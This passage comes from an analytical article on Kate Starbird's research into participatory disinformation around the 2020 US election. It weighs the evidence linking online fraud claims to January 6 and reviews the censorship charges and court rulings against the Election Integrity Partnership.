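Starbird calls this process participatory disinformation. *The Long Fuse* used the term, and in 2023 she and her two Stanford colleagues developed the idea by reconstructing three cases. They worked from a collection of more than a billion tweets, charted how each story spread, and compared the roles of accounts with different numbers of followers. They also read hundreds of posts closely and followed links to other platforms.

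Alongside Sharpiegate, they studied a September claim about ballots in a dumpster in Sonoma County, California. The photographs showed empty envelopes from 2018. The Gateway Pundit credited them to a reader, so the story was not purely top-down, even though three-quarters of the 45,000 tweets about the photographs were shares of one journalist's post or links to a Gateway Pundit article.

The third case was "Maidengate", which began when a woman with 86,000 followers claimed that someone had stolen her mother's vote in Michigan. She told people to check whether they were still registered under old names, then shared the replies as further evidence. Alexander promoted her claim in a livestream, and his team published instructions for filing complaints. The story spread through more than 140,000 tweets, though no one produced evidence of the theft.

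In all three cases, leaders had told supporters to expect fraud, and supporters looked for it. Influencers picked out the most useful posts and passed them up to politicians and media figures, who presented them as proof that the original warning was right. Starbird described these exchanges as "toxic feedback loops" in a 2021 talk covered by GeekWire. The 2023 study compares them to improvisation, in which performers share a goal and a few loose rules but have no script. It also describes the intermediaries in more detail than *The Long Fuse* does, especially the mid-sized influencers who carried claims between ordinary users and famous ones.

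Many people who posted about Sharpies had voted with one, seen the ink bleed through, and sincerely worried about their vote. Starbird and her colleagues described such people as "unwitting" participants and withheld the names of most small accounts. But they still called the whole effort a disinformation campaign, which implies intent to deceive.

Tweets alone cannot establish that intent. The evidence about Trump is stronger because his attorney general, William Barr, testified to the House January 6 committee that he had told Trump the fraud claims were false. The Twitter data does not show what Kirk or Schlapp believed, and they may have been as sincere as the voters they quoted.

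Researchers also disagree about how much ordinary people's participation mattered. In October 2020, Yochai Benkler and colleagues argued that political leaders and the mass media drove the campaign against mail voting. Sharpiegate partly supports their argument, since it stayed small until prominent people took it up. Starbird's three cases show that ordinary people helped make the stories, but she and her colleagues chose cases they had already documented closely and acknowledged that these might not be typical.

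A separate study, *Stop the [Image] Steal* (Matatov, Naaman and Amir, 2022), traced the 40 images that promoters of fraud claims shared most on Twitter. Accounts with small and large followings took part at every stage, as Starbird's account would predict. However, only a few of the images claimed to show evidence of fraud, and accounts with 1,000 to 100,000 followers were less inclined to share those than smaller accounts were. Supporters' photographs may therefore have mattered less to the wider campaign than they did in the Sonoma case.

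### Whether the stories caused the attack

In its summary, the Election Integrity Partnership writes that the stolen-election story "later propelled the January 6 insurrection". This implies both that rioters acted because they thought the election was stolen and that the online stories had given them this belief.

There is strong evidence that the rioters believed the election was stolen. People in the crowd carried Stop the Steal signs, and the movement's organizers had promoted January 6 for weeks. Stephen Ayres, who pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct at the Capitol, told the House committee that he had believed the election was stolen. He followed Trump closely on social media and came to Washington because Trump had asked supporters to come. He said he had not planned to go to the Capitol until Trump's speech that day.

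Researchers at Harvard's Shorenstein Center examined court records for 417 people charged over the January 6 attack. They judged that about a fifth had acted mainly out of support for Trump and another fifth mainly because they believed the election was stolen. The two motives overlap, and defendants had an incentive to present themselves as misled. Even so, the records suggest that both loyalty to Trump and particular claims about ballots mattered.

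It is much harder to show that the online stories created the belief that the election was stolen. Trump made the same accusation in speeches and on television, and many of his supporters might have accepted it without seeing online stories such as the one about Sharpies. The House committee concluded in its final report that Trump was the central cause of the attack.

In a Pew survey from November 2020, only 30% of respondents were very confident that election workers had counted mail ballots as voters intended. The EIP said it was difficult to tell how far media and social media activity had caused this distrust, and that likes and shares may reflect what people already believed. The same caution applies to January 6, but the word "propelled" omits it.

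The EIP's evidence is also thinnest for the weeks just before the attack. Its ticket counts end on November 19, its live analysis ended on November 30, and the tweets behind its figures stop on December 12. Trump's best-known invitation to the January 6 protest, which he promised would "be wild", came on December 19. Starbird's team kept collecting tweets into January, but her three case studies cover events from September to November. For the final weeks, *The Long Fuse* relies mainly on news reports, speeches, and organizers' websites and emails.

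Starbird told the GeekWire audience that she had thought of these accounts as caricatures of partisans until she saw them "come alive" at the Capitol. She was describing her own reaction, and nobody at the EIP matched the accounts in its data to the people who entered the building. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the online campaign supplied reasons, slogans and organizing tools to people who were angry about the result, some of whom joined the attack.

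### Faster counts and advance warnings

Sharpiegate grew while Arizona's result was still in doubt, which suggests that long counts help rumors spread. Morgan Wack and Joey Schafer, who worked on the EIP at the University of Washington, have since linked slow vote counts to the spread of rumors. States could count faster by letting officials process mail ballots before election day. Faster counting would not have stopped the Dominion story, which continued long after the result was clear.

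Another approach is prebunking, which means warning people about false claims before they hear them. The EIP had tried this with its October forecast, but it did not prevent the stories it predicted. Brendan Nyhan, Jason Reifler and colleagues later tested prebunking in experiments in the United States and Brazil. Information about how officials secure elections increased people's confidence in the results, and a follow-up experiment suggested the facts helped more than the warning. But participants read those messages in a survey, without a president and his allies contradicting them every day.

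## What investigations and courts found about the censorship charge

On November 6, 2023, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a 103-page interim report accusing federal agencies of using the EIP to silence Americans. The First Amendment forbids the government to suppress lawful speech, so CISA could not order Facebook to delete a post about mail ballots. The staff said CISA instead helped universities and think tanks set up a group to request such deletions, and that the companies listened because they knew the Department of Homeland Security was involved. According to the report, the affected speech included true statements, jokes and political opinions, mostly from conservatives. The staff said the tickets included posts by Newt Gingrich, Sean Hannity and the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

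The House Judiciary Committee also released the ticket data, so outsiders could check both sides' claims. The complaint about true statements has some basis, because under the EIP's rules an accurate report of mail in a ditch could become a ticket if the person posting it drew the wrong conclusion.

### Who asked for the partnership

The committee's best-known document is an email from Graham Brookie, who ran the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council. On July 31, 2020, five days after the coalition formed, he told colleagues that they had just set it up "at the request of DHS/CISA". Fox News published part of the email when the staff report came out. The House Judiciary Committee (2024) repeated the phrase in a letter to CISA the following March.

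The EIP instead credits the idea to the Stanford students interning at CISA. The timeline in *The Long Fuse* lists a July 9 meeting at which the observatory's leaders presented the idea to CISA. The EIP has also pointed out that a Trump appointee ran CISA at the time and that Trump administration lawyers approved the relationship.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The idea came partly from inside the agency, through the internships, and officials may well have urged Stanford to go ahead. Brookie wrote his email before anyone was arguing about censorship, which makes it better evidence than a denial issued years later. But he led an organization that Stanford had recruited, and he may have heard the story second-hand. The email is good evidence that CISA wanted the project to exist, but not that CISA chose which posts to report.

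### What the tickets show about removals

The Stanford Internet Observatory denied that the EIP had recommended any action to the platforms in *Background on the SIO's Projects on Social Media*, a fact sheet answering critics. The tickets contradict this. In one, an analyst told Facebook, Reddit and Twitter that "we recommend it be removed from your platforms". In another, an analyst asked companies to "flag as false, or remove the posts below". Stanford's claim that the companies made the decisions is better supported, since most of the reported posts stayed up without a label.

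Stanford also denied that CISA had asked the EIP to get tweets removed. The committee's evidence of such requests is indirect. CISA helped fund the program through which CIS relayed local officials' complaints to the EIP. The EIP says that CISA itself sent it no examples of misinformation and that it sent no reports to platforms on the agency's behalf.

However, the EIP did send information to CISA. The Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election ‘censorship’ group* describes a ticket about a November 4 tweet on mail ballots in Georgia. The ticket listed Facebook, Twitter, TikTok, CIS and CISA's Countering Foreign Influence Task Force as recipients. Twitter later took the tweet down. The task force also forwarded complaints to the platforms itself, which its staff called "switchboarding". A platform could therefore receive an EIP report that CISA had also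 seen, as well as similar reports from CISA directly. This supports the committee's case better than Brookie's email does, although it doesn't show that CISA requested the Georgia ticket or that Twitter acted because of it.

Some of the cooperation concerned foreign interference, not the removal of Americans' posts. In October 2020, the NAACP told the EIP that its members were getting threatening emails that claimed to come from the Proud Boys. A related video appeared to show hackers forging mail ballots. EIP analysts found that the supposed election system in the video was a virtual machine hosted in Moldova, and they sent their findings to CISA, which passed them to the FBI. Federal officials soon announced that the campaign came from Iran, and prosecutors later charged two Iranians.

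Starbird's testimony that she did not deal with the platforms for the EIP is harder to assess. InvestigateWest's *The University of Washington is trying to weather a storm of setbacks* reports that a Twitter executive once emailed her personally about a new policy, and that she replied that it was not coming fast enough. The exchange was about a policy rather than anyone's post, so it doesn't directly contradict her testimony, but it shows that at least one executive valued her opinion. Critics also point out that she chaired an outside committee advising the Department of Homeland Security on misinformation, but she took that role after the 2020 election.

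### The claim about 22 million tweets

The most widely repeated version of the charge is that the EIP censored 22 million tweets. That is the number of tweets in the research collection that Starbird's team assembled after the election. *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026) traces many of the false claims about Stanford to Mike Benz, a former State Department official who put the figure at "hundreds of millions" of posts. Renée DiResta was the Stanford observatory's research manager and a defendant in one of the lawsuits, so she has a stake in the dispute.

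In March 2023, the journalist Matt Taibbi wrote that the EIP had succeeded in getting nearly 22 million tweets labeled. Taibbi was one of the writers who had received internal Twitter documents from Elon Musk, the company's new owner. Four months later, a federal judge wrote in a ruling that the EIP's tickets covered almost 22 million posts on Twitter.

According to the Stanford Internet Observatory, the EIP identified 2,890 tweets as possible violations of Twitter's rules and sent its analysis to the platforms. That is about one for every 7,600 tweets in the research collection. The 2,890 figure somewhat understates the possible effect, because deleting a tweet also deletes its retweets. But even with their retweets, quotes and replies, the tweets recorded in tickets made up only a little over a quarter of the collection.

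Starbird waited months to answer such claims in public. She explained in the Pulitzer Center's *The Rumor Clinic* (2024), a profile first published in *Science*, that other researchers had advised her to lie low. The rumor mixed fiction with accurate statements about the EIP, and no partner knew everything the others had done. The Nobel laureate Maria Ressa later told her there is a "golden hour" for correcting a falsehood, and Starbird agreed that her team had missed it.

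### When a private report becomes government pressure

Both sides now have to accept that the EIP reported lawful posts to private companies and sometimes recommended removing them, and that CISA supported the project and saw some of its reports. They also have to accept that the companies made the final decisions and usually took no visible action. They disagree about whether CISA's involvement made the EIP's reports government action.

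A university researcher who complains to Facebook is exercising free speech, and Facebook may act on the complaint or ignore it. The government has less freedom to make such complaints. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. The commission could not ban a book, but its notices mentioned possible prosecution and police officers followed up with visits, so distributors stopped selling the books. The critics' best legal argument is that a polite notice can suppress speech if the recipient has reason to fear the sender.

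Neither the EIP nor CISA, which does not regulate social media companies, had such power. Other parts of the government could threaten the platforms, but in 2020 the president was threatening them for moderating too much. After Twitter put a fact-check label on two of his tweets about mail voting, Trump signed an executive order in May that sought to narrow the companies' protection from lawsuits. Some Democrats in Congress did want stricter moderation, but the companies had little apparent reason to read a ticket shared with Trump's own CISA as a threat to punish them for leaving his supporters' posts up.

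Courts have also held the government responsible without coercion, when it encouraged a private decision so strongly that the decision became the government's own. A federal agency that helps a complaint service get started, funds one of the service's main sources and receives copies of its reports comes closer to that line than an agency that only follows public information. In 2023, the courts disagreed about how close it came.

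### Missouri v. Biden

In 2022, Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals sued federal officials and agencies over pressure on social media companies, mainly about COVID-19 but also about elections. Neither the EIP nor Starbird was a defendant. Private plaintiffs named Starbird in a separate suit, although InvestigateWest reported that Louisiana had sued her.

On July 4, 2023, Judge Terry Doughty in Louisiana issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is under way. He wrote that, if the allegations were true, the case arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history". Among other things, he barred the agencies from working with the EIP or similar projects to get protected speech removed.

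Judge Terry Doughty's account of the facts had serious problems. He quoted a White House official's angry, profane email to Instagram as an example of coercion. Masnick and Cushing, in *terry doughty*, their collected posts about him on the website Techdirt, point out that the official was complaining about a fault that kept President Biden's account from gaining followers.

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Louisiana, threw out nine of the injunction's ten prohibitions that September. It struck down the one about the EIP partly because the researchers were not parties to the case and might have free-speech rights. But it agreed that several agencies had probably violated the First Amendment. In October the judges added CISA, finding that its dealings with the platforms had probably gone beyond passing on information. The Supreme Court suspended the injunction later that month.

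In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the suit. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that each plaintiff had to connect a particular official's pressure to a particular platform's action against that plaintiff's posts. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun doing so before many of the contacts at issue. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order covering future conduct, they also had to show a real risk of future harm. Barrett added that many of Doughty's findings appeared to be clearly wrong.

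Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, dissented. He would have let one plaintiff, the Louisiana activist Jill Hines, continue her suit and would have ruled that officials had probably violated her rights. His dissent focused on White House pressure over COVID-19, not on the EIP. The majority did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment. It reversed the Fifth Circuit and sent the case back to the lower courts.

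### Hines v. Stamos

Hines had also sued people and institutions behind the EIP, including Starbird, Stamos, Brookie and Stanford. Her co-plaintiff was Jim Hoft, the founder of The Gateway Pundit. America First Legal, a group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, brought the case in 2023 and called the EIP's work probably the largest program of mass surveillance and censorship in American history.

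The case went to Doughty, who let the plaintiffs collect evidence from the defendants. He dismissed the case in July 2026. Hoft did not appeal, but Hines did, and on November 24 a Fifth Circuit panel of three judges, all appointed by Republican presidents, upheld the dismissal.

Hines based her argument on timing. On September 8, 2020, the Democratic National Committee sent the EIP more than 200 web pages and posts, including a post in which Hines urged people to lobby their representatives to end the COVID-19 emergency. Facebook moderated her page within a day of the submission, and she inferred that someone at the EIP had pointed her out.

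The judges reject this inference in the passages of the opinion that DiResta quotes. The evidence included no communication about Hines between the EIP and Facebook, and Facebook had taken no action on the post the EIP received. A note in the EIP's records described her COVID-19 posts as outside its scope. Hines's lawyers argued that Slack or Zoom messages might still contain proof, but they had never asked for those messages. The judges also wrote that EIP participants "sometimes recommended actions" to platforms, which is further evidence against Stanford's denial.

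The dismissal is significant because Doughty had been receptive to the broader theory in 2023 and had given the plaintiffs a chance to find evidence. But because Hines could not trace her injury to Stanford or Stamos, the court had no power to decide whether the EIP's relationship with CISA was lawful. The case also failed partly for lack of personal jurisdiction, a court's authority over defendants based in other states. Neither ground prevents someone else from suing if records show that an EIP report, made with federal involvement, led a platform to remove that person's post.

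In 2023, Doughty and the Fifth Circuit both accepted much of the censorship theory on a preliminary record. DiResta overlooks these rulings when she writes that the theory "has lost in every court that has examined the evidence". The plaintiffs then lost at the Supreme Court. No court has since found that the EIP censored anyone, though none has ruled after a trial that the government's part in the project was lawful.

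Project Veritas sued for defamation over an EIP post about its Ilhan Omar video, which the researchers had treated as part of a coordinated disinformation effort. A federal judge in Seattle dismissed the suit in 2022, ruling on the merits that the disputed statements were protected opinion. The decision established that the researchers could publish their judgment of the video, but it did not concern their reports to platforms.

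### The State Department's files

In August 2026, Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, published documents about the department's former Global Engagement Center, which had worked against foreign propaganda. She presented them as proof of the center's part in a "2020 election censorship-by-proxy operation". DiResta (2026) disputes that description in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*. *The Long Fuse* had already disclosed in 2021 that the center submitted tickets, so evidence of a few more contacts would add little. A document showing that the center had demanded the removal of Americans' posts, and that a platform had complied, would matter much more.

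### How Starbird's work changed

The House committee demanded years of Starbird's communications and interviewed her for about four hours in June 2023. She told the Pulitzer Center that she felt she had to speak in a "completely bulletproof" way because someone might leak any careless phrase. She and a colleague, Ryan Calo, argued in *Science* that some politicians' real reason for disliking the research was that it could weaken campaigns to mislead the public. That may be true of some, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that researchers recommended removals.

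Stanford's observatory lost staff from late 2023 and had wound down by June 2024. Tomson, Starbird and colleagues write in *Being Sensemakers* (2025) that political and legal attacks made it hard for some partners to continue. The University of Washington helped pay for its researchers' defense, and one staff member called that support critical to the center's survival.

The CIP studied the 2024 election without formal research partners. Its staff published their findings for journalists, election officials and the public, and occasionally asked officials how a procedure worked. Tomson and colleagues write that the staff did not liaise with social media platforms, law enforcement or political parties, and so dropped the practice at the center of the censorship charge.

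A rumor about overseas ballots shows how the new method worked. On September 23, 2024, Trump claimed that Democrats were preparing to cheat by using the law that lets Americans abroad vote. An undergraduate found his post in a search of X and logged it. Graduate students then traced the claim's spread and studied the law, while their manager called an election technology expert and a former teacher who had voted from abroad. About a week later, the team published an explanation. In 2020, analysts might also have tagged X. This time they left the post to the platform and followed the rumor through the lawsuits that Republicans filed over overseas ballots in several states.

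For this work, the Center for an Informed Public (2024) gave itself two hours to produce a short note, two days for an article and two weeks for a deeper analysis. It had far less data than before. Musk's company had raised the price of access so steeply that researchers who could once download 100 million tweets a day were limited to about 10,000, according to InvestigateWest. Facebook's owner had also closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to search the company's public posts. The center could no longer make network maps like the 2020 ones on which the list of repeat spreaders depended.

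It is hard to tell how much the censorship charge changed the center's practice. The lawsuits gave its researchers a strong reason to stop contacting platforms, but the partner that had handled much of that contact had also closed, and X's owner was openly hostile to their work. Most of the federal side of the arrangement is gone too. DiResta notes that the government has closed the Global Engagement Center and cut CISA's election-security work.

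Starbird has continued to work publicly with election officials. At an event in July 2026, she interviewed Julie Wise, the elections director for King County, Washington, who said that rumors, not voter fraud, were the biggest threat to elections (Stettler, 2026, *Rumors, not fraud, threaten elections*). The center has said that it stayed out of contact with platforms in 2024, but that account does not cover the 2026 midterms.
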